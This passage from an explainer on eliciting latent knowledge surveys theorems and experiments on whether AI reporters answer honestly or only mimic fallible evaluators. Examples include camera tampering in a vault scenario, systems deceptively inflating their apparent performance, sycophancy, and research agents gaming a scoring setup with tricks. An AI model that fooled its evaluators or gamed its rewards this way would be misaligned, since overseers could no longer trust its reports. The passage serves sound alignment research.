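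The margin also grows if the reporter needs fewer examples. With 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would probably leave no errors, whereas a billion examples would require a rate of about one in a billion. But some ways of learning from less data, such as letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor, could favour the human simulator. And in the hardest cases the direct translator is a complicated function, which may need a lot of data to learn.

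Labelling a billion examples with extreme care would take a lot of work, so Christiano and colleagues would concentrate most of that care on the labels that matter. If the developers have some unlabelled situations in which the two reporters would disagree, they can use the gradients of the loss to calculate which training examples most affect the reporter's answers there. If a handful of examples push the reporter towards the human simulator, the developers can remove them or relabel them more carefully.

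Labels needn't be perfect for this to work. In *A problem and three ideas*, Christiano describes someone who counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden behind something else, as do people who study the video later. If the model has no information about the hidden chair either, the wrong label does no harm, because a direct translator would have given the same answer. Christiano therefore aims for labels that aren't wrong in any way the model can identify.

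### Two theorems about feedback

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl and colleagues prove a formal version of this intuition. They use causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow into a decision shows what information the system has when it decides, and an arrow into the reward shows what the reward depends on.

Their introductory example is an AI weather reporter. It sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, receives a question and chooses an answer. If the question is about a measurement, the system gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the system may be able to infer it, but nobody has measured it. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, and the developers can't directly reward correct answers about sunshine.

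The diagram also represents changes in circumstances. If the reports start coming from a hotter country, the mean temperature might be 20°C instead of 10°C, or the wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". If the gauge jams and another weather station supplies the feedback, the best policy is to stop repeating the faulty reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements. Friedl and colleagues call a system robustly capable if it chooses the best policy for its reward under every such change.

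The reporter has to stay honest through changes like these without any further reward. Friedl and colleagues contrast this with an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, but only because the auctioneer hands it over to the winner. A reporter in use may gain nothing from answering honestly, so training has to give it a tendency to do so anyway.

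Suppose a software engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an AI system learns to predict correctness. Let Y be whether the code is correct, E the engineer's verdict and D the system's answer. The system's reward is 1 if D matches E. On simple code the engineer is always right, so a system that aims to match Y behaves the same as one that aims to match E. On code written to hide a subtle fault, E can be "correct" when Y is "incorrect", and the two systems then give different answers.

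Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, in every training situation, the same policies are best for both. Their Lemma 1 covers any training strategy that may produce any system that performs perfectly in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that leads to much worse behaviour in situations outside training, the strategy may produce a system that is still fully competent but pursues the bad goal in those situations.

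Theorem 5.1 deals with evaluators who make learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system sees,

the most probable value of E ≠ the most probable value of Y.

In the camera exploit, for example, someone who knows what the action sequence does can predict both that the evaluators will say the diamond is present and that it's probably gone. By Theorem 5.1, if training includes even one kind of situation like this, every robustly capable system is dishonest. This follows because the reward depends on the evaluator's verdict, so the best answer is the most probable verdict, and a robustly capable system gives it. But by the earlier result of Richens and Everitt, the system's world model is accurate enough for it to believe a different answer.

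Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator. This is a broader category than the human simulator, because the evaluator it imitates could be an assisted person or an automated procedure.

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but errs in at least one situation outside it. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof compares a reward for giving the most probable truth with a reward for matching the evaluator's verdict. The same answers maximize both rewards throughout training, but not in the situation where the evaluator errs, so Lemma 1 applies. In the invented example, the thousand perfect labels fall under Theorem 5.2, and the five bad ones bring the case under Theorem 5.1.

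### What the theorems rule out

Much of Theorem 5.2 follows directly from its premise of indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could output either. Since the evaluation simulator also has a perfect training record, it's unsurprising that training may produce it. The theorem is still useful because it shows what a solution has to change. But it gives no probability, so training could be nearly certain or very unlikely to produce the simulator.

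The abstract states more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest system with certainty. That wording could mislead, because the network's architecture and gradient descent can still favour one reporter over the other when feedback depends only on behaviour. Such a strategy counts as indifferent only while the developers don't know which reporter training favours. So the theorem is partly about what the developers don't know, and evidence about how training generalises could take a strategy outside its scope.

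Theorem 5.1 has a stronger conclusion, but applies only to systems that do as well as possible in training. A direct translator that disagrees with five labels out of 1,000 falls short of the best score, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Real training often stops short of the optimum, so a method could have some margin for error in practice, even though in the theorem a single kind of learnable mistake is enough to rule out honesty. That margin may shrink as systems get better at earning their reward.

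Unlike Theorem 5.2, Theorem 5.1 also requires that the system's answer affect nothing except its reward, which isn't true in the vault. Both theorems assume that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, so an honest system has nothing difficult to translate. Friedl and colleagues' basic reward formula further assumes that the evaluator has a correct world model and lacks only observations, whereas the vault's evaluators also have a poorer world model. Dropping these assumptions would probably make honesty harder to achieve. It would also require a new definition of honesty, because it isn't clear what would count as an honest answer about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the system's world model.

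Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result earlier, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, for a different kind of feedback. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a system's behaviour and training rewards what they prefer. They prove that if the people see only part of what happens, then under certain conditions training is guaranteed to produce a system that deceptively inflates its apparent performance, goes out of its way to make a good impression, or both. They also ask what developers could learn from the feedback if they knew exactly what the people could and couldn't see. Sometimes the feedback is enough to determine what the people want, up to an additive constant. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains no matter how much of this feedback developers collect.

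### Ways around the theorems

Better labels and better-informed evaluators would bring more of the hard scenarios into training. Theorem 5.2 would still apply if the evaluators erred in any situation, but they might err in fewer dangerous ones. Other methods try to end the indifference, for instance by adding a penalty that breaks the tie or by giving feedback on the system's internals as well as its answers.

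Christiano proposed doing this with two labelling processes, one simple and one more careful. In the crudest version, developers train the reporter on easy questions with labels from the simple process, then test it on harder questions that the simple process got wrong, according to the careful one. If the reporter fails, they start again. Suppose that in the invented example, an expensive investigation uncovers 20 of the 40 covert tamperings. The developers would discard a reporter that simulates ordinary evaluators, because it would get all 20 wrong, but the direct translator would pass.

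A reporter that simulates the careful investigators would also pass, and would then miss the other 20. Christiano hoped that simulating a sufficiently elaborate investigation would be harder than reporting the truth. He also looked for a more efficient procedure, because restarting until a reporter passes could take a very long time.

The test depends on having some reliable labels for hard cases. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical unlabelled data but different best weightings of the supervisors, and show that no procedure can do well in both without reliable labels. The number of labels needed to choose the weights depends on an effective dimension that is always smaller than the number of supervisors, however large the student's representation is. This applies to their linear students, and the reliable labels have to come from the same population as the questions of interest.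 For the vault, that means finding out what happened in some of the hard scenarios.

Another approach is to accept that evaluators make mistakes and model the beliefs behind them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an evaluator who gives a robot hand a good rating when it is only in front of a ball. If the developers know that the evaluator thought the hand was grasping the ball, they can conclude that grasping is good and reward that instead. They don't need to know the evaluator's beliefs exactly, provided their model is flexible enough to represent everything the true one could. This approach can recover what people want from mistaken feedback, but in the case of the looped recordings, the owner's wishes were already clear. A model of the evaluators' beliefs would explain why they approved of the footage, but the developers would still need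 another way to find out that it was fake.

Bengio and colleagues propose training the predictor on records that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", instead of treating what people say as a target for its answers. In the vault, the record would be that an evaluator called the footage genuine. This is true even when the footage is fake, so an honest predictor can fit it without penalty. To explain each such claim, the predictor must include "X is true" among its hidden variables and give it a probability. The same variable can help explain many claims from different sources, and sometimes direct measurements too. To find out whether the footage is genuine, a user then asks about that variable rather than about what an evaluator would say.

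Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems of this kind. Theorem 5.1 doesn't seem to apply directly, because no reward compares the hidden variable with an evaluator's verdict. The ambiguity behind Theorem 5.2 is harder to avoid. A variable named "X is true" might track what well-informed people would say about X, which would match the truth on most of the data. Bengio and colleagues assume that the variable will usually track the truth, because the truth gives a more compact explanation across many contexts, but they say that experiments need to confirm this. They also acknowledge that their design doesn't fully solve ELK, since the network might have beliefs that never appear in its verbal explanations.

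Developers could also learn how well reporters generalize by training them on easy questions and testing them on hard ones. The experimenters need to know the right answers to the hard questions but keep those answers out of training. The evidence so far gives little support for relying on this kind of training alone. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that no technique they tested did reliably well on three realistic challenges.

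## How far language models carry correct answers from easy questions to hard ones

In 2021 Christiano proposed an experiment to test whether honesty carries over from questions people can check to questions they can't. It starts from a language model that predicts both English and French text but has seen few translations. Trainers teach it to answer questions in English about French grammar and word meanings, and check its answers with a textbook and a dictionary. Then they ask about a French sentence's tone, which they can't judge. The model must have learned something about tone, because tone affects which words come next. Bilingual speakers, who didn't judge tone during training, grade its answers.

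Christiano guessed that supervising two kinds of question wouldn't be enough. He thought success was more likely if trainers also rewarded plausible answers about tone, which would leave only models that told the truth or bluffed convincingly. He put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%. He also worried that the test was too easy, since a model will have read many honest explanations of French and few convincing fakes. A better test might use a game that the model plays well but has never read about.

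### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human evaluator with a small language model. They first fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, which means that they trained it further on one narrow task. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and a much larger model learned from its labels. They also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do. They measured success as

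share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. The setup differs from training on easy questions alone, because the supervisor also labels questions that it gets wrong.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining computation. On 22 language benchmarks, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size. Students did worst at reward modelling (predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer), which was the task closest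 to how developers train real assistants. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap on this task and almost never more than 20%.

Burns and colleagues got better results by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. On the language benchmarks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered (the gap between the supervisor and the same student trained on correct labels) from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students. For chess, passing labels up through a chain of models of intermediate size helped. No method worked well in all three settings.

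Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Without the confidence term, they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if they repeated some of its errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the first pass through the data ended. On the language benchmarks, stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires the correct labels.

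This copying resembles what a human simulator does, although larger students repeated fewer of the errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn that this trend may be misleading. Pretraining gave their models little practice at imitating small language models, whereas a system that has read a lot of human writing may find human mistakes easy to predict. The pretraining text may also have contained the answers to many benchmark questions in some form. They partly addressed the concern about pretraining text by testing a vision model that had been pretrained without labels. After learning from labels produced by AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the model was significantly more accurate than AlexNet.

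Later theory gives several reasons why a student model can outperform its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger or different regularization (penalties that favour some fits over others), and ending training before the student has fully learned the supervisor's errors. Developers can control all of these, but without correct labels they may not know when to end training.

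*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) tests generalization from easy to hard questions more directly. It divides six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, estimated from models' results, and compares training on one level with testing on another. Across model families and sizes, training helped significantly less when the two levels were further apart, whether the training questions were the easier or the harder ones. This is discouraging for the baseline, because the questions on which a reporter would be most useful may be much harder than any that evaluators can answer.

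### Choosing labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without the evaluator's judgments and looked for labels that fit together according to the model itself. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and a set of unlabelled claims such as "this solution is correct". It searches for the true and false labels with the highest score

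U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

ICM measures mutual predictability by giving the model all the claims but one, with their labels, and computing the probability the model assigns to the remaining claim's label. It does this for every claim and sums the log probabilities. The number α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction. For example, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right. Without such rules, the search can label every claim "true", which makes the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

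There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, for example eight, and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, favouring unlabelled ones with a logical connection to claims that already have labels. It can also go back to a labelled claim.
3. The model predicts this claim's label from the other labelled claims.
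4. If the new label contradicts an old one, ICM compares the consistent options for the pair and keeps the one that scores best.
5. If U has risen, ICM keeps the change. If U has fallen, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely the larger the fall and the longer the search has run.

In one small example, the claims are that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of each. The rules allow only one claim in each pair to be labelled true. Labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless scores highly because each label makes the other more probable under the model's concept of "harmless".

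Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Meta's open Llama 3 models on the finished labels. The table compares their accuracy with that of the same models trained on correct labels or human labels.

| Task | ICM's labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Judge solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels |
| Judge answers that may reflect common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels |
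| Choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% with human labels |
| Choose which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% with correct labels |

The blog task comes closest to eliciting latent knowledge. The five people Wen and colleagues hired to judge such pairs were right only about 60% of the time, so their labels couldn't have taught the model to do this well. Wen and colleagues also used the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet and a version of ICM to label 5,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, then trained an assistant using those labels. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

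ICM failed on a task that its designers built to make it fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM's labels were no more accurate than chance, because how the model judges poems has nothing to do with whether they mention the sun.

Much simpler methods also do well on the same benchmarks. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with random labels into the model's prompt. This alone recovered 53–93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. When they then used the model's predictions from each round as the examples for the next, removing contradictions each time, they recovered 83–100%. Even randomly labelled examples show the model what the task is, so a good score on these benchmarks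 may require little more than making the task clear.

When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels gained roughly 10 percentage points of accuracy, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing. They suggest that training on the larger set teaches the model something new, which elicitation can't do. They also found that some of the correct answers had leaked into the TruthfulQA test, because ICM's consistency rule for that test groups answers that have the same correct label. In one group, each of the four answers names a different city (London, Rome, Moscow or Saint Petersburg) as the biggest European city that isn't its country's seat of government. These answers contradict each other, so a model that knows they have the same label can infer that they are all false.

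*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods of this kind succeed when the model's prior, meaning what it expects before it sees any labels for the task, is already close to the process that produced the data. This condition may hold for school maths. But labels based on what an evaluator would say can predict each other just as well as true labels, so the score U doesn't favour the truth, and the outcome depends on which of the two concepts is more prominent in the model.

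### Three challenges for elicitation without good labels

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. In these benchmarks, truth is usually the most prominent difference between the examples, about half the claims are true, and the model can give every question a definite answer. An owner asking about the vault can't rely on any of these features. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack each of them and tested a range of methods using the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1. The models judged each claim without writing out their reasoning.

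Some methods only change the prompt, as in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments. Others train a probe, a simple classifier that computes a truth score from the model's internal activations. The easy-to-hard probe is trained on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and is then used to judge statements on a harder subject. Two unsupervised probes, CCS and PCA, use no labels. CCS searches for a direction in the activations along which a claim and its denial get confident and opposite scores. PCA uses the direction in which the differences between claims and their denials vary most.

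Canavan and colleagues added methods that make an unsupervised probe also fit the easy labels, hoping this would lead it to the right concept. They also added ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, hoping that truth would be among the prominent concepts these found, even if it wasn't the most prominent. They weighted the probes either by whether each agreed with the rest or by how well it did on the number comparisons.

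#### Features more prominent than truth

For this challenge, each school maths problem came with one right and one wrong solution. In one version, the prompt said a professor had given a particular answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Other versions altered the punctuation or tense of one solution. The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Altering punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and altering tense changed it by less than 2. The professor's opinion is the most worrying of these distractions, because a method that follows it reports what an authority believes even when the model could work out the answer.

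Two other datasets contain rival features without any such additions. LIAR contains political statements labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. Even when the question in the prompt was whether a statement was factually correct, every method except the PCA ensembles gave labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites. Even when the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except repeated prompting with the model's own predictions gave labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

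#### Training sets with few examples of one kind

Evaluators looking for rare sabotage may have thousands of safe examples and hardly any dangerous ones. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with Ctrl-Z, a dataset of ten-command sequences in which a language model carries out a computing task. In the malicious sequences, the model also downloads and runs dummy malware. Safe examples made up 50%, 99% or 100% of each training set.

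The score for this test is the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5. When the training sets were 99% or 100% safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75. It doesn't use the unbalanced data. It was trained on comparisons of numbers, so its score of 0.87 at detecting malware with the larger Llama model is striking. On the smaller model it reached only 0.67, although 0.75 was possible with balanced data.

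A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but no commands in the malicious ones, so a method could have gained some of its score by recognising which model wrote the commands. Unsupervised methods already did poorly with balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute to prominent features such as answer length.

Repeating the test on school maths gave an unexpected result. The unsupervised probes subtract the average activation for prompts ending in "true" and for those ending in "false", so that they don't just detect the last word. If every claim in the training set is wrong, this should also remove the information about truth. Yet CCS and PCA did at least as well with such a set as with balanced data. They did significantly worse when every claim was right, which seems more likely in practice.

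#### Questions the model can't answer

The dataset for this challenge mixes maths solutions with political claims that have no objective answer, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give right and wrong solutions extreme scores and political claims middling ones. Canavan and colleagues measured this by

relative confidence = ½V(maths) / [½V(maths) + ½V(politics) + ¼(difference in means)²],

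where V is the variance of the scores. The result approaches 100% if the political scores all lie close to the average maths score, and it is 50% if the two sets of scores are distributed identically. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the means are equal, even 60% leaves the political scores with two-thirds of the variance of the maths scores.

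CCS erred by learning to separate maths from politics, which differ more than right and wrong answers do. Repeated prompting erred by treating the political claims as ordinary facts, and it labelled all the liberal ones correct. If the diamond's owner got an equally confident answer about it, they would have no reason to suspect that the predictor had never worked out where it was.

#### Why no method was reliable

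The ensembles and combined methods helped only sometimes. PCA ensembles didn't track political leaning on LIAR, but they did track toxicity on Civil Comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, a PCA ensemble weighted by the easy labels ranked the maths solutions worse than it should have. Repeated prompting did better on Civil Comments but was badly overconfident about politics. Even the easy-to-hard probe was unreliable, because its success on Ctrl-Z depended on model size and didn't carry over to the other challenges.

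The study tests no methods that fine-tune the model and no weak-to-strong training, so the confidence term that helped GPT-4 remains untested here. The mixture of maths and politics is also artificial. Larger models might represent truth more prominently, as the Ctrl-Z result hints, but they would probably represent human opinion more prominently too. Whether the representation of truth or of opinion grows faster matters more than average scores on ordinary benchmarks.

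### Describing the evaluator to the model

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) keeps the faulty feedback but tells the model about its faults. Each training prompt describes the evaluator who will judge the answer, and training rewards the model for satisfying that evaluator. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training. If the model has learned how the rewarded answer depends on the evaluator, it may give the answer that this better evaluator would reward. Harris and colleagues think it is easier to describe accurately how one gives feedback than to give feedback that accurately reflects what one wants.

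Harris and colleagues first experimented with political writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers from progressive and conservative viewpoints, each either strong or moderate, and the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. One version was trained with labels giving the correct viewpoint, another with shuffled labels and a third with no labels. The researchers then labelled the evaluator "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training, and tested the model on 1,350 new pairs of prompts that took opposite sides of an issue. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model treated the two sides alike.

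The model with correct labels was even-handed on 64.8% of the pairs, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled ones. But the original Llama model, given the same instruction and no biased training, scored 82.0%, although it refused more often. Harris and colleagues fairly point out that this model had no bias to overcome. Still, the result shows that the labels limited the damage from biased training, not that they brought out anything the original model would have withheld.

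The other experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and about half the answers were wrong. Each evaluator had a suggestibility s. When the user's answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for calling it incorrect and s for calling it correct. When the answer was right, the model received the larger of 1 and s for calling it correct and 0 for calling it incorrect. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated it as a percentage. In the final test, the prompt stated a suggestibility of 0%.

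Averaged over nine runs, the model with correct labels wrongly agreed with the user on 21.6% of the problems, against 47.9% without labels. Its accuracy was 73.8% instead of 51.5%. Six of the runs learned to respond strongly to the label, and three stayed sycophantic. Harris and colleagues excluded a range of suggestibility levels from training, but they chose which saved version of the model to keep by testing it at s = 0.25, inside that range. Known answers therefore still influenced the outcome there.

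The reward formula explains part of the difference. When s is below 1, as it is in half the training range, rejecting a wrong answer earns more reward than agreeing with it. The labelled model could therefore learn from reward that honesty earns more with less suggestible evaluators, and the test at 0% continued the same trend. The average value of s was 1, so a model without the label would earn the same average reward by always agreeing as by always telling the truth. The experiment shows that a model can learn a rule from labels and extend it along a numerical scale, but not that it can find a standard of honesty that no evaluator in training rewarded.

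The political experiment comes closer to this, since none of the four viewpoints was even-handed. But "unbiased" lies between moderately progressive and moderately conservative, and Llama had already learned what the word meant. In the vault example, an ideal evaluator would have to know about camera exploits that every real evaluator misses. A model trained on labelled grades of investigation might interpret "ideal evaluator" as the most thorough investigator, and report what that person would conclude even if they would miss the exploit. Harris and colleagues similarly object that the model may treat each label as referring to an evaluation that really takes place, and discount a purely hypothetical one. They expect the model to give such labels some weight, but say they are uncertain. A more informative experiment would give every evaluator in training the same blind spot and test whether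 the model, when given the label for an ideal evaluator, reports what they all missed.

### What experiments with known answers can establish

Researchers can score these experiments only where they already have answers or standards, so the failures are more informative than the successes. A method that follows a professor's opinion on school maths probably can't be trusted to ignore evaluators' opinions about a hacked camera. Success on school maths is weaker evidence, because people understand the subject and have written about it at length. The blog task is a partial exception because the annotators couldn't do it well, but researchers still had answers to score against because the bloggers had stated their gender.

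Known answers can also influence how a method is developed and scored. Burns and colleagues checked results against correct labels many times while developing their techniques, though they kept GPT-4 and about half the language tasks out of that process. An unsupervised probe doesn't indicate which end of its scale means "true", so Canavan and colleagues used whichever end scored better. Those probes' scores, though poor, are therefore somewhat inflated.

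*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) showed how well a search for training methods can do when correct answers are available for scoring. Two of the researchers spent seven days adapting four earlier methods so that a small Qwen model could teach a larger one to predict preferences between chatbot replies. They recovered 23% of the gap between the small model's performance and that of the larger model trained on correct labels. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

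Some agents bypassed the problem, including one that found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak supervisor. The researchers disqualified the tricks they detected. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best remaining method also recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding, so its gains were not limited to one dataset. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 at production scale, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The search also needed scores at every stage, and nobody could supply them for facts hidden from everyone involved.

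Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets with the defects that real uses are likely to have, because a method may otherwise fail without anyone noticing. Shrivastava and colleagues found such a failure when they reran ICM on the Alpaca comparisons. The accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before ICM had finished labelling 256 examples. They could see the drop because they had the benchmark's labels, but someone using ICM on questions that nobody can answer would have had no labels to check against.

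## Getting better labels from operators and AI-assisted evaluators

The person operating the vault's actuators usually knows what happened there, even when viewers watching on a screen may not. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest having a trusted person operate the actuators, try to fool the viewers, and then label the scenario. This adds correct labels to the training set for footage that the viewers would have misjudged.

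### The operator's hundred vulnerabilities

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An onlooker who suspects tampering thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the footage is genuine. The onlooker may be just as clever as the operator but has a harder task, because the operator can use any vulnerability that works and the onlooker has to think of that same one.

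If onlookers check three of the hundred at random, they miss 97% of these attacks. Training now penalises a reporter that simulates an onlooker each time the onlookers miss an attack, while it penalises the direct translator only when the predictor also fails to detect the operator's trick.

But a reporter could also simulate a much more thorough onlooker. Any onlooker could have understood number 9 once the operator explained it. A reporter that knows only what people know, but checks all hundred vulnerabilities, would find it. Drawing every conclusion that follows from human knowledge would take far too much computation, so Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that does the best it can. In their counterexample, this reporter misses an operator's attack only when the predictor also misses it. The direct translator gets those cases wrong too, so the labels again don't distinguish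 the two reporters.

The direct translator and the thorough simulator disagree once the vault's AI system finds an attack that depends on a fact no human knows. Only the direct translator reports such an attack. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a transistor quirk that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. Operators could not have staged this attack in training because none of them knows the physics.

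### Assistants that teach evaluators or argue before them

The obvious next step is to teach the operator more physics. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean everything people do to improve their world models, from reading books to running experiments. AI assistants could speed this up, and the operator could then stage attacks that nobody would have understood before. But the owner would first need assistants that report their findings truthfully. Iterated amplification and debate are two proposals for training such assistants, and both break hard questions into parts a person can judge.

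Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, explained the two proposals to the podcaster Daniel Filan using the example of someone choosing a holiday. With unlimited copies of themselves, they could ask one copy to look up flights, another to compare climates and a third to read the travel restrictions. Each copy could consult further copies, which produces a tree of questions. In iterated amplification, developers approximate this tree by first training a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. A person who can hand parts of a problem to that model can solve harder problems, so the developers train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together. Each repetition adds a level to the tree.

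Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum debate in which two AI systems take turns making short statements, after which a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example of choosing a holiday, one debater names a destination and the other objects that the traveller's passport won't be ready. The first replies that paying for a faster passport would cost less than flying to the alternative.

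A debate follows a single path down the tree. If every question has three sub-questions and the tree is ten levels deep, there are 59,049 questions at the bottom, and the judge has to look at only one. The judge can learn something about the others from it only if the critic would have steered the debate toward a flaw if there were one. One transcript from untrained debaters is therefore weak evidence. Developers would train a model to win many debates, hoping that it learns to give correct answers because a good opponent would expose wrong ones. They could also train another model to imitate the human judges, so that people needn't read every transcript.

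*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One debater writes a large change to some software, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value. They trace the function step by step until their disagreement narrows to how a library behaves. The first debater quotes the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A person can quickly check the version number without reading the rest of the code.

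### Why learning may be cheaper than explaining

Christiano and colleagues describe a case where assistants aren't enough, even if they honestly teach the operator as much as they can. Gradient descent built the predictor's world model, while people improve theirs through changes they understand. We have no particular reason to expect both processes to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. An assistant good enough to teach people everything the predictor knows might take far more computation to train than the predictor.

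They draw a comparison with a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It might cost much more to train a system that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Training large networks on biological data could even be the best way to understand biology, and people might then know little about those networks except that they predict well.

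The bad reporter here makes the best inferences it can from everything assistants could teach people within the budget. The successive reporters compare as follows for attacks the predictor has recognised.

| What onlookers need to know to spot the attack | Simulated onlooker | Best use of existing human knowledge | Best use of what assistants can teach | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
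| A trick that everyone checks for | Reports it | Reports it | Reports it | Reports it |
| One of the hundred vulnerabilities | Usually misses it | Reports it | Reports it | Reports it |
| Physics that assistants can teach within the budget | Misses it | Misses it | Reports it | Reports it |
| Physics that only the predictor has learned | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Reports it |

Each improvement in the labels rules out a worse reporter but leaves a better-informed one that still matches every label. This is progress, because the owner is safe from more kinds of attack. The last row matters only if the vault's AI system can find such attacks, which it might if its search uses the predictor's full knowledge.

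Christiano and colleagues go on to consider imitative generalization, which searches directly for the world model that lets people predict best.

### Whether the objection is only about cost

A critic pointed out in 2022 that this counterexample shows only that debate or amplification might need a lot of computation, not that they would give wrong answers. A diamond owner has little reason to mind, since nothing bad happens if somebody else protects their own diamond with less computation. A careful developer could give the reporter enough computation to keep up with the predictor, and could also train the vault's planner through debate, with the judge choosing among action sequences after hearing arguments for and against them. The critic granted that the extra computation matters more for companies racing to build powerful AI, which may not accept a method that slows them down.

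One of the 2021 report's authors agreed that the methods based on doing science feel as if they would work with enough computation. The report stresses how much computation they need because the other counterexamples are stranger and harder to state. But the author guessed that even then, helping people improve their understanding wouldn't work, at least not without a lot more research. The training data would still be finite, and nobody has a scheme for collecting it. It isn't clear that a tree of people asking each other questions would ever discover all the relevant science, however long they spent on it, and a guarantee of this seems close to a solution to ELK. A large enough tree might also come to contain reasoning that pursues goals of its own.

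The author added that it is hard to tell whether a method is limited by its budget or by what it can do. If the assistants can't discover a fact, more debates won't help, and nobody knows in advance which facts those are. So the critic is right about what the published counterexample shows, but an unlimited budget wouldn't make these methods safe to rely on.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

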